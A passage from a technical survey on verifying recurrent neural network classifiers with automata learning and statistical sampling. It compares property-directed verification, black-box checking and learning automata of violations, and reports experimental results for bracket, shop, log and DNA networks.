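A related mistake is to keep drawing words until the result looks good enough. Budde and colleagues show that recomputing an interval after every sample, and stopping once it is narrow, makes even the Clopper–Pearson method unsound. Of the ten tools they examined that let the user set the precision in advance, only two used a provably sound method by default. Stopping an equivalence test at its first disagreement is harmless, since the automaton has already failed the test.

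Practical versions of L* sometimes reach a limit on time or states while disagreements remain. Suppose the last test found k of them among m words. If the true disagreement exceeds some value ε*, the probability of exactly k differences is at most C(m, k)(1 − ε*)^(m−k), where C(m, k) counts the ways to choose which k words differ. Bounding the power by an exponential, as before, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula that Mayr and colleagues use:

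ε* = (1/(m − k)) ln(C(m, k)/δ).

When k = 0, this bound reduces to the earlier one. With five disagreements among 4,606 words and δ = 0.01, it gives 0.0091, although the observed rate is 0.0011. Much of the difference comes from a loose step in the proof, which leaves out the small probability of getting the five disagreements. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for the same data is 0.0028.

Mayr and colleagues (2021) replace this formula with one that holds whichever test is last. If test i uses mᵢ words, they compute (mᵢε + ln C(mᵢ, k))/(mᵢ − k) for every test the algorithm could reach and take the largest value. They report this bound for automata extracted from a network trained on sequences with two kinds of brackets. When they lowered the requested ε from 0.005 to 0.0005 and then to 0.00005, the mean bound rose from 0.0056 to 0.044 and then to 0.16. Someone who saw only the requested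 ε would think the last automata were the most reliable. The bound equals ε when no disagreement remains, so some runs at the stricter settings must have ended with many disagreements unresolved.

The words on which disagreement remains are still useful for checking a requirement. If R accepts one of them and A rejects it, that word shows a real violation, whatever the bound.

### Words that the bound leaves out

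Statistical model checking was first developed for systems that behave randomly, such as a protocol that sometimes loses messages, where the probabilities are part of the system. Mayr and colleagues point out that in their setting neither the network nor the requirement is random. All the randomness comes from D, which the tester chooses.

Long words show how much this choice matters. With a stopping probability of 0.1, words of 100 or more symbols have a total probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027, so the network can fail on all of them, and even on every word of 88 symbols or more, and still meet a bound of 0.0001. A sample of 46,052 words, the number needed for this bound at 99% confidence, contains on average 1.2 words of 100 or more symbols, and about 29% of such samples contain none.

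Reducing the stopping probability to 0.01 makes 37% of the words that long, but the bound still permits failure on every word of 917 symbols or more. Short words also become rarer. The probability of aeb drops from 0.0027 to 0.00036, so a bound of 0.001 no longer rules out a disagreement on it.

Random sampling can also miss faults that don't depend on word length. For example, a network over the 38-character alphabet of the email example might accept any word that contains a particular six-character trigger string. With a stopping probability of 0.1, fewer than two in a billion random words would contain the trigger. An automaton that ignores the trigger could have a fidelity of 99.9999%, and lowering the bound to the trigger's probability would take about 2.6 billion words. High fidelity is therefore no evidence about a trigger rarer than ε.

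Inputs in use follow their own distribution Q. The bound carries over to Q only if D gives enough weight to everything that Q produces. If no word is more than c times as likely under Q as under D, the probability of disagreement under Q is at most cε, but c can be very large. Suppose that 1% of a shop's real sessions have 100 or more events, while D is the distribution with stopping probability 0.1. Then c is at least 376, and a network that fails on exactly those long sessions fails on 1% of real sessions, although the probability of a violation under D is only 0.000027.

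The same limit explains how the classifier for Hadoop logs could pass its test and still accept forbidden artificial sequences. If its 16,800 abnormal test logs were independent draws from one source, the zero-failure formula gives a miss rate of at most 0.00027 on that source, at 99% confidence. The bound does not cover the artificial sequences, which came from a different distribution.

Testers can also choose D to expose more faults. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found 109 violations when they generated test words from the proposed automaton, compared with 94 when they used the plain random distribution. But if testers find no violations this way, the result applies only to the automaton's distribution. The generator also avoids repeating words, so the draws are not independent and the formulas above do not strictly apply.

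The bound does not protect against an adversary, who needs only one forbidden word that the network accepts, however improbable that word is under D. A guarantee would require exactly zero disagreement between the network and the automaton. No finite sample can establish this when there are infinitely many words, so it requires methods that don't rely on sampling.

### Testing the network without the automaton

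We can bound the probability of a violation without H by drawing words from D and running both the network and the requirement's DFA on each one. If the network accepts no forbidden word among (1/ε) ln(1/δ) draws, its probability of violating the requirement is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. The proof is the same as the one for disagreement, with "violates" in place of "disagrees".

Using the automaton also gives no more information than testing the network directly on the same sample. Suppose H satisfies the requirement and agrees with R on all m words. Then H accepts every sampled word that R accepts, and A accepts it too, so the sample contains no violation and the direct test passes. The direct test can also pass when R and H disagree, because they may disagree on words that have nothing to do with the requirement. With five such disagreements among 4,606 words, using H yields the bound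 of 0.0091, while direct testing still yields 0.001. Direct testing also avoids the growing samples, since there is only one test to pass.

Direct testing can give an even tighter bound when forbidden words are rare. Because A is a DFA, we can sample from D restricted to the words that A rejects. If these words have total probability f under D, and the network rejects 4,606 of them in a row, it violates the requirement with probability at most 0.001f. For f = 0.001, that bound is one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for the same number of words drawn from all of D.

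Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, model a network's behaviour as a labelled transition system, a graph of states and the steps between them. They use random sampling to estimate directly how often the network satisfies a requirement. Some requirements concern single states, and others are temporal, meaning that they concern the order of events. On two networks that predict the next character of a text, they found satisfaction rates too low for either network to count as safe. Both networks satisfied the state requirements better than the temporal ones.

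Checking the state requirements usually needed only a small fraction of the model, but checking the temporal ones needed samples covering up to 20% of the computations. This percentage depends on the total number of computations, so it does not translate into an ε and a δ. The zero-failure formula does not apply either, because these networks did violate their requirements. The quantity of interest is their failure rate, which a Clopper–Pearson interval is designed to bound.

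An automaton does have one statistical advantage, because a single agreement test covers any number of requirements. If the disagreement is at most ε, the probability that the network violates any given requirement that H satisfies is also at most ε, even if someone wrote the requirement after seeing H and the sample. Testing N requirements directly on one sample takes ln(N/δ)/ε words, and the list must be complete before sampling starts. The saving is modest, though. For a hundred requirements with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the direct test needs 9,211 words, fewer than the tenth equivalence test in a run of L* needs. A requirement added later needs a new sample of 4,606 words, which is little work for most networks.

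The automaton is much more useful than sampling for finding improbable violations. The search through the product of H and A follows every transition, including those that random words almost never take. In the shop example, the loop on e gives a candidate word made of an a, fifty e's and a b. Random sampling with a stopping probability of 0.1 would produce this exact word about six times in 10²⁹ draws, but replaying it takes one run of the network. If the network accepts the word, the path through the product also suggests what went wrong.

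## Checking requirements while the automaton is being learned

The search for violations can start before L* finishes learning an automaton, since for a network L* may take very long or never finish. L* proposes a series of automata as it learns, and the early ones have only a few states, so checking one against the requirement takes almost no time. Any counterexample then becomes the next input to test on the network.

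This is a form of learning-based testing, in which a tester infers a model of a program from the tests run so far and uses it to choose the next tests. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), a review of 52 papers, traces the idea to Weyuker and to Budd and Angluin in the early 1980s. Budd and Angluin considered a test set adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the program. This standard is stricter than requiring tests to run every line of code, because tests can do that and still leave some of the program's behaviour untested.

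### Black-box checking

In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) combined learning with model checking. They had in mind a user who must run acceptance tests on a system without access to its design or internal structure. They assumed that the system is deterministic and that the tester knows its input alphabet, can always reset it to its initial state, and knows an upper bound n on its number of states.

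The straightforward strategy is to reconstruct the whole machine and then check the requirement on it. Two different machines with at most n states always respond differently to some word of at most 2n − 1 symbols, so trying all words of that length is enough to identify the system. With three input symbols and ten states, there are 3¹⁹ such words, or about 1.2 billion. Peled and colleagues point out that this can be wasteful. If the requirement is that a certain error message never appears, a tester should watch for the message during the reconstruction and stop as soon as it appears.

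Their own strategy therefore checks every automaton that L* proposes. If the automaton allows some forbidden behaviour, the tester tries that behaviour on the system, which either confirms an error or gives L* a counterexample. If the automaton satisfies the requirement, the tester compares it with the system, using a conformance test that Vasilevskii and Chow developed in the 1970s. For an automaton with l states and p input symbols, this test takes on the order of l²n·pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹ steps and finds any difference from a system with at most n states. The tester first assumes that the system has l states, then l + 1, and so on up to n. If no test finds a difference, the system satisfies the requirement, provided that it has at most n states.

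Each additional state that the system might have makes the test about p times longer. In the worst case, every strategy needs an exponentially long test, because the system might be a "combination lock", a machine that reaches its last state only after one particular sequence of n − 1 symbols and returns to the start after any wrong symbol. A tester who has not tried all pⁿ⁻¹ sequences cannot rule out a lock that opens on one of the others. The secret trigger string in the email classifier would be a fault of this kind. Peled and colleagues call such machines pathological and prove that, for almost all randomly generated machines, a test of polynomial length finds an error if there is one.

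Without a bound on the number of states, the tester can run the procedure for as long as time permits. Any error it finds is still real. If it finds none, then a requirement on finite words either holds, or both the system and any words that violate the requirement are larger than a limit that depends on the time spent. For a network, the only available bound may be the number of different values its memory can hold, which is far too large for a conformance test.

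### The loop for networks

Khmelnitsky and colleagues replace the conformance test with random sampling and call the result property-directed verification. Given a network R and a DFA A for the requirement, the procedure repeats these steps:

1. L* queries the network until its observation table is closed and consistent, and proposes a DFA H.
2. A model checker decides whether L(H) ⊆ L(A).
3. If the inclusion fails, the model checker returns a word that H accepts and A rejects, and the network classifies it. If the network accepts the word, the procedure reports a violation and stops. Otherwise L* uses the word to correct H, and the loop starts again.
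4. If the inclusion holds, the procedure draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such word to correct H, and the loop starts again. If the whole sample contains none, the procedure reports that the requirement is satisfied.

The sampling in step 4 tests only whether L(R) ⊆ L(H), because extra words in L(H) can't hide a violation.

In the shopping cart example, suppose the network accepts exactly the words that the faulty three-state automaton accepts, including aeb (add a product, empty the cart, buy). L* first finds that the network accepts λ, a and e but rejects b. After a few more queries, it proposes a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the words without b. None of these words breaks the cart rule, so the automaton passes the check. The random sample might then contain ab, a legal purchase that the network accepts but the automaton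 rejects.

Adding ab makes the table inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the suffix b and then proposes the three-state automaton. The model checker returns aeb, the network accepts it, and the procedure stops. Not counting the random sample, the network has classified 22 words to fill the table.

One of those 22 words was aeb itself, which L* needed for the table entry in row ae and column b. The procedure could have stopped there, but it does not compare the answers to membership queries with the requirement. It does not check the answers for the words from step 4 either, although those words can also be violations. Pellen and colleagues add a runtime monitor to their version of black-box checking, a program that compares the system's answers with the requirement as they arrive.

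### The correctness theorem

Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for each of the procedure's two possible results. If it reports a word as a violation, the network accepts that word although the requirement forbids it. If it reports that the requirement is satisfied, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a random word is a violation is below ε.

The first part holds because A rejects the reported word and the replay confirmed that the network accepts it. The second part uses the same reasoning as for a finished automaton. The last H satisfies the requirement, so it rejects every violation. The final sample gives confidence 1 − δ that the probability of drawing a word that the network accepts and H rejects is at most ε. This argument covers only one sample, but the loop may draw many, so the implementation increases the sample size each round.

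The theorem applies only if the procedure stops, but L* may never finish when L(R) is not regular, even if the network satisfies the requirement. For example, if a network has learned balanced parentheses and the requirement is that no word begins with a closing parenthesis, a sample can always contain a word nested more deeply than the current automaton can handle. In practice, very deep words are rare enough that some sample will probably miss them and end the loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore defend the procedure by its performance in experiments.

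### Comparison with random testing and full extraction

For their main experiment, they generated random DFAs with up to 30 states over a five-letter alphabet and trained an LSTM network on words labelled by each DFA. They kept the 30 networks with more than 95% accuracy on the training set. They made each requirement by turning some of the rejecting states in the network's source DFA into accepting ones. The requirement therefore allows every word the source DFA accepts, so any violation is also an error on the task the network was supposed to learn.

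They checked 138 such requirements with three methods, using ε = δ = 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per run. Random testing runs the network and the requirement on random words. "Extract, then check" finishes learning an automaton with L* before checking the requirement.

| Method | Requirements with a violation found | Mean time (seconds) | Mean queries to the network | Mean length of counterexample |
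|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 | 28,318 | 11 |

Random testing found the most violations. Property-directed verification was more than four times as fast, used a tenth of the queries and returned much shorter words, but it missed at least 13 violations that random testing found.

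Property-directed verification is faster partly because it can stop earlier. It can report success after a single sample of about 16,600 words. Random testing had to draw about 16.6 million words before it could report success, so in practice it continued until it found a violation or ran out of time. Property-directed verification took 21 seconds on average, so at most four of its runs can have reached the ten-minute limit. In at least nine cases, then, it must have reported that the requirement was satisfied although random testing found a violation.

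These reports do not contradict the theorem, which allows violations with a total probability below ε. A fairer comparison of speed would also use the much smaller zero-failure sample for random testing. Random testing would then take less time and probably find fewer violations.

Property-directed verification has a much clearer advantage over full extraction, which used 130 times as many queries and found barely a quarter as many violations. Full extraction produced automata with 319 states on average, compared with 26 for property-directed verification, even though no source DFA had more than 30. This is probably because L* also learns the network's errors, which may not follow a simple pattern. Checking the early automata avoids most of this work.

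### Choosing the random words

The distribution used in step 4 affects how many violations the procedure finds. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran it on the same 138 requirements with three ways of generating words and a limit of 300 seconds:

| Source of test words | Requirements with a violation found | Mean time (seconds) | Mean queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random words | 94 | 89 | 14,647 |
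| Words generated from H | 109 | 37.6 | 12,857 |
| Search guided by the network | 30 | 176.6 | 34,260 |

They generated words from H with an algorithm that samples from the language of a DFA, drawing both words that H accepts and words that it rejects. The guided search uses the network's numerical output, and the network accepts a word when this output exceeds 0.5. The search starts from the empty word, extends words one symbol at a time, and gives each word the score 1/|output − 0.5|. It therefore favors words whose output is close to the threshold between acceptance and rejection.

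Searching for borderline words did worst by every measure, although they seem a sensible place to look for errors. The researchers attribute the result to their scoring function, which did not lead the search towards likely mistakes. A network can be wrong about a word even when its output is near 1, and such a word gets a low score. The network and H may also agree on a borderline word.

Guided search also needs access to more than the network's accept-or-reject output. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which learns automata that read trees instead of words, drops a similar search and uses only random samples, whose size grows with each round. The method then works with any classifier that accepts or rejects inputs, regardless of architecture, and the confidence level covers the entire series of equivalence queries.

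### Networks that recognise contact sequences

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested networks on a task from epidemiology. A contact sequence is a list of people in which each person met the next, with every meeting later than the one before, so that an infection could have passed along the list. They trained one network on each of seven data sets of recorded contacts from places such as a hospital, a high school and several workplaces. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on their test sets. The requirement was only that every two neighbouring people in a sequence had met at some time, regardless of the order of the meetings.

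All three methods found a violation in every network. Property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds on average and random testing 0.48 seconds, while full extraction took almost eleven minutes. Both methods that use an automaton always returned a sequence of two people. Random testing returned sequences of two to seven people for six of the networks and a sequence of 71 for the seventh.

A two-person counterexample is easy to interpret because it consists of one pair who never met but whom the network treats as contacts. With a sequence of 71 people, a developer would still have to find out which pair caused the error, or whether the length did. However, the training sequences had between 5 and 15 people, so a network that accepts a forbidden pair on its own may never have learned to classify such short inputs, and it might reject longer sequences that contain the same pair. Testing the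 pair within sequences of 5 to 15 people would show whether the pair or the short length caused the error.

In all seven runs, property-directed verification stopped at an automaton with two states. An automaton this small can contain almost no information about who met whom. The model checker was therefore useful mainly for producing short forbidden words, which the network turned out to accept.

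### Faulty flows

A loop in the automaton can help show whether a single counterexample is one odd word that the network misclassifies or a sign of a more general fault. In the shop example, the loop on e turns aeb into the family a eⁿ b, in which the customer adds a product, empties the cart n times and then buys. H accepts all these words although the rule forbids them, and replaying them on the network shows how many it accepts too.

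Khmelnitsky and colleagues call such a pattern of repeated errors a "faulty flow". They first noticed one in a network that wrongly accepted the word abcee, where abce forms a loop in H. The network also accepted (abce)ⁿe for every n from 1 to 100, and the requirement forbids all of these words.

They then automated the search. The program splits a counterexample w into a beginning w₁ and a rest w₂ in every possible way. It finds the loops that start at the state the product automaton reaches after reading w₁, inserts n copies of a loop v, and runs the network on w₁vⁿw₂ for n from 1 to 100. If the network accepts more than 20 of these 100 words, the program reports a faulty flow. It found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples from the main experiment.

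The threshold is lenient, since a network may reject 79 of the 100 words and still count as having a faulty flow. The program also tries every loop along the counterexample, which gives it several chances to pass the threshold. Even so, a network that accepts 21 forbidden words built on one loop has more than an isolated error. The result does not establish how the network behaves for larger n, because its hidden state can keep drifting with each repetition even though the automaton returns to the same state.

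For a developer, the family a eⁿ b is more informative than aeb alone. It suggests that the network does not treat emptying the cart as removing its contents, and that training examples with purchases after an e might help. Random testing finds violating words but no loops, so a developer would have to work out the common pattern from the words.

### Evidence from protocols and controllers

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, ran a much larger evaluation, but on conventional software. They used 77 models of Bluetooth devices, of implementations of the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and of industrial controllers from the RERS 2019 verification challenge. The models had 310 known violations of requirements in total. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

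For 118 of the violations, they could also learn the complete model and check it afterwards. Black-box checking needed on average 3% of the queries that this took, and at most 53%. On the RERS controllers, some of which were too large to learn completely, it found an average of 96% of the violations. In the 2025 version of the study, Pellen and colleagues had reported figures of 3.4% for the queries and 94% for the RERS violations.

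Very incomplete automata were often enough to reveal violations. The systems had 210 states on average, but the automata that did so had only 17. One controller with 3,966 states violated five of its 17 requirements, and automata of about 14 states revealed all five.

Black-box checking saves few queries when there is no violation to find. On 43 fully learnable models that satisfied at least one requirement, it needed on average 92% as many queries to finish as learning the complete model did. When there was a violation to find, the runtime monitor helped less than black-box checking itself. Finding a violation took on average 79% as many queries with the monitor as without it, though for some violations the monitor increased the number.

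Unlike in the experiment on networks, black-box checking clearly outperformed testing without a learned model when Pellen and colleagues compared the two on 48 violations. They used a random tester that avoids inputs it has already tried after the same sequence, and allowed it ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. The tester found 32 violations, only 17 of them with every seed, while black-box checking found all 48 every time. The comparison somewhat favours black-box checking because the researchers selected violations that it could find with low to moderate effort.

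The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. A protocol error may appear only after a specific series of messages, and some of these systems have up to 200 possible inputs, so they resemble combination locks. The networks read only five letters and had learned from random DFAs. Peled and colleagues found random machines easy to test. The networks' errors may also have been spread over many ordinary words, where random testing has a good chance of finding them.

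The figures from protocols and controllers may not apply to networks. Every benchmark was a finite machine, which the researchers simulated from a stored model. A learner that receives correct answers must eventually reconstruct such a machine, but a network may have no equivalent finite automaton. The stored models also came from earlier work on automata learning, so the benchmarks leave out systems for which nobody had managed to learn a model.

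Because the researchers had these models, they could skip the final conformance test as soon as the learned automaton was equal to the system. Nobody can tell when this happens with a network, so the final sample is unavoidable. A protocol implementation also responds after every input, so one query shows its behaviour at each step. A network that classifies whole words gives only a single yes or no per query, so L* needs more queries to get the same amount of information.

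In both settings, checking every intermediate automaton works far better than checking only the last one. The advantage over random testing was different on networks, where the method was faster and found shorter counterexamples but not more violations.

Mayr and colleagues also object that, to use black-box checking on a network, someone must write the requirement in a form that a model checker can process, usually temporal logic or a DFA. This rules out requirements such as balanced brackets, even though a simple program could check whether the brackets in any given word balance.

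## Learning an automaton of the violations

Mayr and colleagues propose applying L* directly to the set of violations, V = L(R) \ L(A), where R is the network and L(A) is the set of words that the requirement allows. The network satisfies the requirement exactly when V is empty, so the learned automaton shows whether it does. The method needs neither a model of the network nor a model checker.

An automaton of the whole network can be wrong about the words on which the network breaks a rule. In *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr (2019) trained a network on sessions from an online shop with seven kinds of event. The network misclassified only one in 16,000 test sessions, but it accepted a session in which the customer emptied the cart, listed the products twice and then made a purchase. Most of the automata that Mayr extracted from the network rejected this session, so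 checking the shop's rules on them would not have revealed the error.

### Answering the queries

To answer a membership query, one checks whether the network accepts the word and whether the word violates the requirement. The answer is yes if both are true. For an equivalence query, one draws random words and compares this combined answer for each word with the proposed automaton's output.

For the shop network with three symbols that wrongly accepts aeb, L* first queries λ, a, e and b. All four answers are no, because the cart rule allows λ, a and e, and the network rejects b. L* therefore proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. With a stopping probability of 0.1, about 4.6% of random words are violations, so a sample of a few hundred words almost certainly contains one. L* adds it to the table and continues. An automaton for the network alone needs only three states, but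 the correct automaton for V has six because it must keep track of both the network and the requirement.

The requirement only has to return a verdict on a given word. It can be a parser for a context-free grammar, a Python script or another neural network. Nobody has to build its complement, since flipping its verdict on each word has the same effect. No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it generates all the words that a given DFA accepts, so a model checker for arbitrary grammars cannot exist. (For the simple bracket languages in the experiments, such an algorithm does exist.)

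In their 2021 follow-up, Mayr and colleagues extend the method to any combination of networks and requirements with "and", "or" and "not", so it can compare two networks by learning the set of words that exactly one of them accepts. They trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar and another on a smaller language contained in it. Both passed a check that they accept only words of the grammar, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. The comparison then returned a non-empty automaton, and the researchers inspected it and found that the second network rejects the empty word. L* always queries the empty word first, so it can find such a difference before drawing any random words.

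### Making the learner stop

V may not be regular, in which case L* may never finish. Mayr and colleagues therefore use Bounded-L*, which limits the number of states and the length of the words that L* may query. Once the table is closed and consistent, Bounded-L* proposes an automaton, tests it and counts its states. The run ends if the automaton passes the test or exceeds the state limit. If not, L* adds the counterexample to the table and continues. The run also ends if filling the table would require a query longer than the word limit, in which case Bounded-L* returns the last automaton it proposed.

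Bounded-L* counts the states only after proposing an automaton, so the automaton it returns can exceed the limit. In one of Mayr's experiments, with a limit of ten states, 20 runs on the same network returned six different automata with 11 to 13 states. The runs differ because their counterexamples come from random samples.

Only a limit on word length or running time, not a limit on states, stops an extraction whose table never becomes closed and consistent. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) reports an extraction that ran for 21 hours, made 4.8 million membership queries and found about 16,000 states without reaching its first equivalence query.

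In the same competition, the time needed to model a whole network varied widely. For six of the eleven classifiers, learning produced automata with at most ten states that passed the random test within three minutes. For four others, runs of up to 21 hours had not produced an automaton that passed, and for the last one the best submission was an automaton that rejects every word. If one of the difficult networks satisfies a requirement, learning its violations avoids this work, because the set of violations is empty and an automaton with one state can describe it.

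### A certain result and a statistical one

By the main theorem, the network violates the requirement if the returned automaton accepts any word or failed its last test. If the automaton accepts no word and passed its last test, the network violates the requirement with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

The first outcome is certain because L* makes a state accepting only when the table contains a word that leads there and belongs to V. The network has already accepted that word, and the word violates the requirement, so it cannot be a spurious counterexample.

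The clause about a failed test covers runs that end early. Suppose queries may have at most 16 symbols and the sample for the empty automaton contains a violation of exactly 16 symbols. To add this word to the table, L* would have to query its one-symbol extensions, which are too long. The run then ends and returns the empty automaton, even though the sample contains a real violation.

The second outcome amounts to a plain random test. Until L* finds a violation, every entry in its table is 0, so it can only propose the automaton that rejects every word. Testing this automaton means checking whether the sample contains a violation, which is the same as testing the network directly against the requirement. If the sample contains one, every later automaton accepts at least one word. The evidence for an empty result that passed its test is therefore always a single sample, plus one query for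 the empty word and one for each symbol.

The reported sample sizes are consistent with this. With ε = δ = 0.01, the runs on the cruise controller drew 669 words on average, while the direct test needs only 461. The extra words guard against errors in repeated tests, but a run that ends with the empty automaton stops after the first test.

Learning therefore doesn't help find the first violation, unless the empty word or a single symbol is one. No model checker supplies improbable words, as one does in property-directed verification, so if violations are rare, L* stops before learning anything about them. This matters less when violations are common, as they probably were in the networks of Khmelnitsky and colleagues.

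### Results on five kinds of network

Mayr and colleagues ran each experiment five times per setting. The table gives mean times in seconds for one setting per network, with ε = 0.0005 for the bracket networks and ε = 0.001 for the others. The last column gives the time to extract an automaton of the whole network.

| Network | Requirement on accepted words | Violation found | Time to first violation | Time to finish | Time to extract network |
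|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | Follow the bracket grammar | no | – | 0.07 | 6.0 |
| One kind of bracket | Contain only the letter c | yes | 0.08 | 10 | 6.0 |
| One kind of bracket | Opening brackets, then a larger number of closing ones | yes | 0.07 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Two kinds of bracket | Follow the bracket grammar | yes | 42 | 216 | 105 |
| Shop | No purchase from an empty cart | yes | 0.7 | 103 | 7.9 |
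| Shop | No two purchases in a row | yes | 37 | 428 | 7.9 |
| Cruise controller | Brake only after accelerating | no | – | 0.08 | 135 |
| File-system logs | No symbol known only from abnormal logs | yes | 1.3 | 456 | not reported |
| File-system logs | Symbols 4 and 21 at most five times in total | no | – | 254 | not reported |
| DNA promoters | Contain a TATA box | no | – | 66 | timed out |

An empty result bounds the violation rate only for the distribution of the test words. Mayr and colleagues describe these words only for the DNA network, where they drew sequences of 50 letters. For the other networks they instead give the lengths of the training words (up to 20 symbols for brackets, up to 16 for the shop and the cruise controller). It is not obvious which distribution to use, and in the 2023 competition Mayr and colleagues tried three options: drawing the length uniformly from a range,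 copying the lengths in the validation data, and using every word up to a given length. Copying the validation lengths gave better automata on three of the networks that never passed the test.

#### Brackets

The first network learned a restricted bracket language from 500,000 words and classified all 50,000 validation words correctly. A word in this language is a series of blocks, each of which is either the letter c or a nest of brackets around at most one c. When Mayr and colleagues checked the network against this grammar, they found no violation even among 147,556 random words.

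The other two requirements are deliberately wrong for this network. The third forbids every word of the bracket language, so a network that has learned the language violates it on every word it accepts, and V equals L(R). Learning the violations is then the same task as extracting the network, and the final samples had the same mean size. Yet learning the violations took 0.8 seconds on average, while extraction took 6.0. Since such a large difference can arise on the same task, small differences between the two methods elsewhere in the table mean little.

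The network for two kinds of bracket was 99.65% accurate and did violate its grammar. Of the five runs with ε = 0.005, one found a violation and took 122 seconds. The other four took less than 0.03 seconds together, only enough time for each to draw one sample and stop at the empty automaton. They reported no violation, which the theorem allows if violations are rare enough. At a violation rate of about 0.00015, four out of five samples of this size would contain none.

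#### Planted faults in the shop

For the shop, Mayr and colleagues added forbidden sessions to the 100,000 training words and overfitted the network so that it would learn to accept them. The network made no errors on 16,000 test words. The method found violations of both rules, which shows that it can recover known faults, but it may not have done so in every run. With ε = 0.01, one run for the second rule finished in 0.002 seconds, about as fast as the empty runs on the cruise controller, so it probably missed the planted faults.

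#### The cruise controller

The advantage over checking an extracted automaton is clearest for the cruise controller. Checking the extracted automata had produced violations, but neither replay nor two million random words per automaton confirmed any of them. All runs that learned the violations directly ended with the empty automaton, and the largest run took 66,847 words and half a second. Its sample also covers violations on words that the extracted automata reject, which the search through two million words did not cover.

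Mayr and colleagues conclude that their method is typically much faster than extraction when the requirement probably holds. But in those cases their method draws only one sample, while extraction learns a whole automaton. A direct random test would have reached the same verdict in as little time.

#### File-system logs

All ten runs found forbidden sequences that the classifier for Hadoop logs accepts, although it had never labelled an abnormal test log as normal. Finding the first violation took a few seconds on average.

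The classifier's decision rule may explain part of this. The network predicts the probability of each next symbol, and the classifier labels a log as normal if the probability of the whole sequence exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. Each additional symbol lowers this probability, so short sequences exceed the threshold more easily. Even a network that gave all 29 symbols equal probability at every step would assign about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to any sequence of four symbols, so the classifier would label all of them normal. If the violations are mostly short, the fault lies as much in the fixed threshold as in what the network learned.

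The result for the second requirement on logs is hard to interpret without knowing how the test words were distributed. If the words were ten symbols long and every symbol was equally likely, only about one in 56,000 would contain symbols 4 and 21 more than five times in total. A sample of 8,295 words would probably contain no forbidden word, so any classifier would pass.

#### DNA promoters

A promoter is a stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active, and some promoters contain a TATA box, a short region rich in the letters T and A. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on 16,455 human promoters to recognise those with a TATA box. They wrote the requirement as a Python program that looks at six fixed positions and checks whether A and T together outnumber C and G. Every attempt to extract an automaton of the network timed out, but the direct check finished at all settings. At the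 strictest setting, it drew 105,967 sequences and took 14 minutes.

This sample tested the requirement far more thoroughly than the sample for the logs did. If all four letters are equally likely, about 66% of random sequences fail the A and T condition, so the network correctly rejected roughly 69,500 forbidden sequences. Mayr and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property. They checked only that it accepts no sequence without a TATA box, and a network that rejected every random sequence would also pass this check.

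### Reading the errors from the automaton

When the result is not empty, the learner could stop at the first 1 in the table, which already proves a violation. In the 2021 follow-up, Mayr and colleagues let it finish because the resulting automaton describes the errors as a group.

For the rule against buying from an empty cart, the shortest path highlighted in the paper is "open a session, list the available products, buy". The automaton also shows that the rule fails whenever the customer lists the products during an open session. A developer can infer that the network may treat looking at products like adding them to the cart, and can train it on more sessions that separate the two. The automaton for consecutive purchases contains the path "open, list, buy, buy". The first purchase on this path is made with an empty cart, so the path shows that the network also breaks the empty-cart rule.

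The automaton for the file-system logs has seven states. Several of its paths show that the classifier accepts logs whose first or second symbol is known only from abnormal logs. This pattern is more specific than a list of misclassified logs, and a developer can use it to decide which kinds of sequence to test next.

Only the words recorded in the table are certain violations. The automaton also accepts words that were never run through the network, and some of these may be spurious. Suppose the network violates a rule with probability 0.0005 and ε = 0.001. An automaton that accepts nothing then meets the bound, and so can one whose accepted words are mostly not violations. As with an automaton of the whole network, comparing the probability of the accepted words with ε helps before trusting the automaton.

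A DFA cannot accurately describe some errors. For example, if a network fails only when brackets close in the wrong order at arbitrary depth, no DFA captures the pattern exactly. Tree automata, as in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, can represent such nesting.

### The cost of a full description

Learning an automaton of the violations can take much longer than extracting one of the whole network. For the shop, extraction took between 8 and 36 seconds on average, depending on the setting. Learning the violations took 103 to 191 seconds for the first rule and 148 to 428 for the second, and one run took 600 seconds. On the file-system logs, the slowest run took almost 19 minutes.

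One reason is that an automaton for V may need as many states as the product of an automaton for the network and one for the requirement. The network's behaviour may also be less regular on forbidden words than on other words, because its training data usually contain few forbidden words labelled as acceptable. The first violation appears much earlier, in less than four seconds on average at every setting for the first shop rule. Someone who only needs to know whether the network violates the requirement can stop there and restart the learner later if the violation alone does not explain the fault.

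Later work by the same group extends the idea of learning only the relevant part of a network to language models. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) combine GPT-2 with an automaton that allows only certain continuations, and learn an automaton of this combination without modelling the rest of GPT-2. Their learner also skips continuations that have probability zero. On random automata with about 1,000 states and many such continuations, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard version. In the project's final report, *Verificación de Sistemas Inteligentes con Componentes con Capacidad de Aprendizaje*, Yovine, Braberman and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 90 times over their earlier algorithm, and smaller resulting models.

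## Numeric inputs and probabilistic outputs

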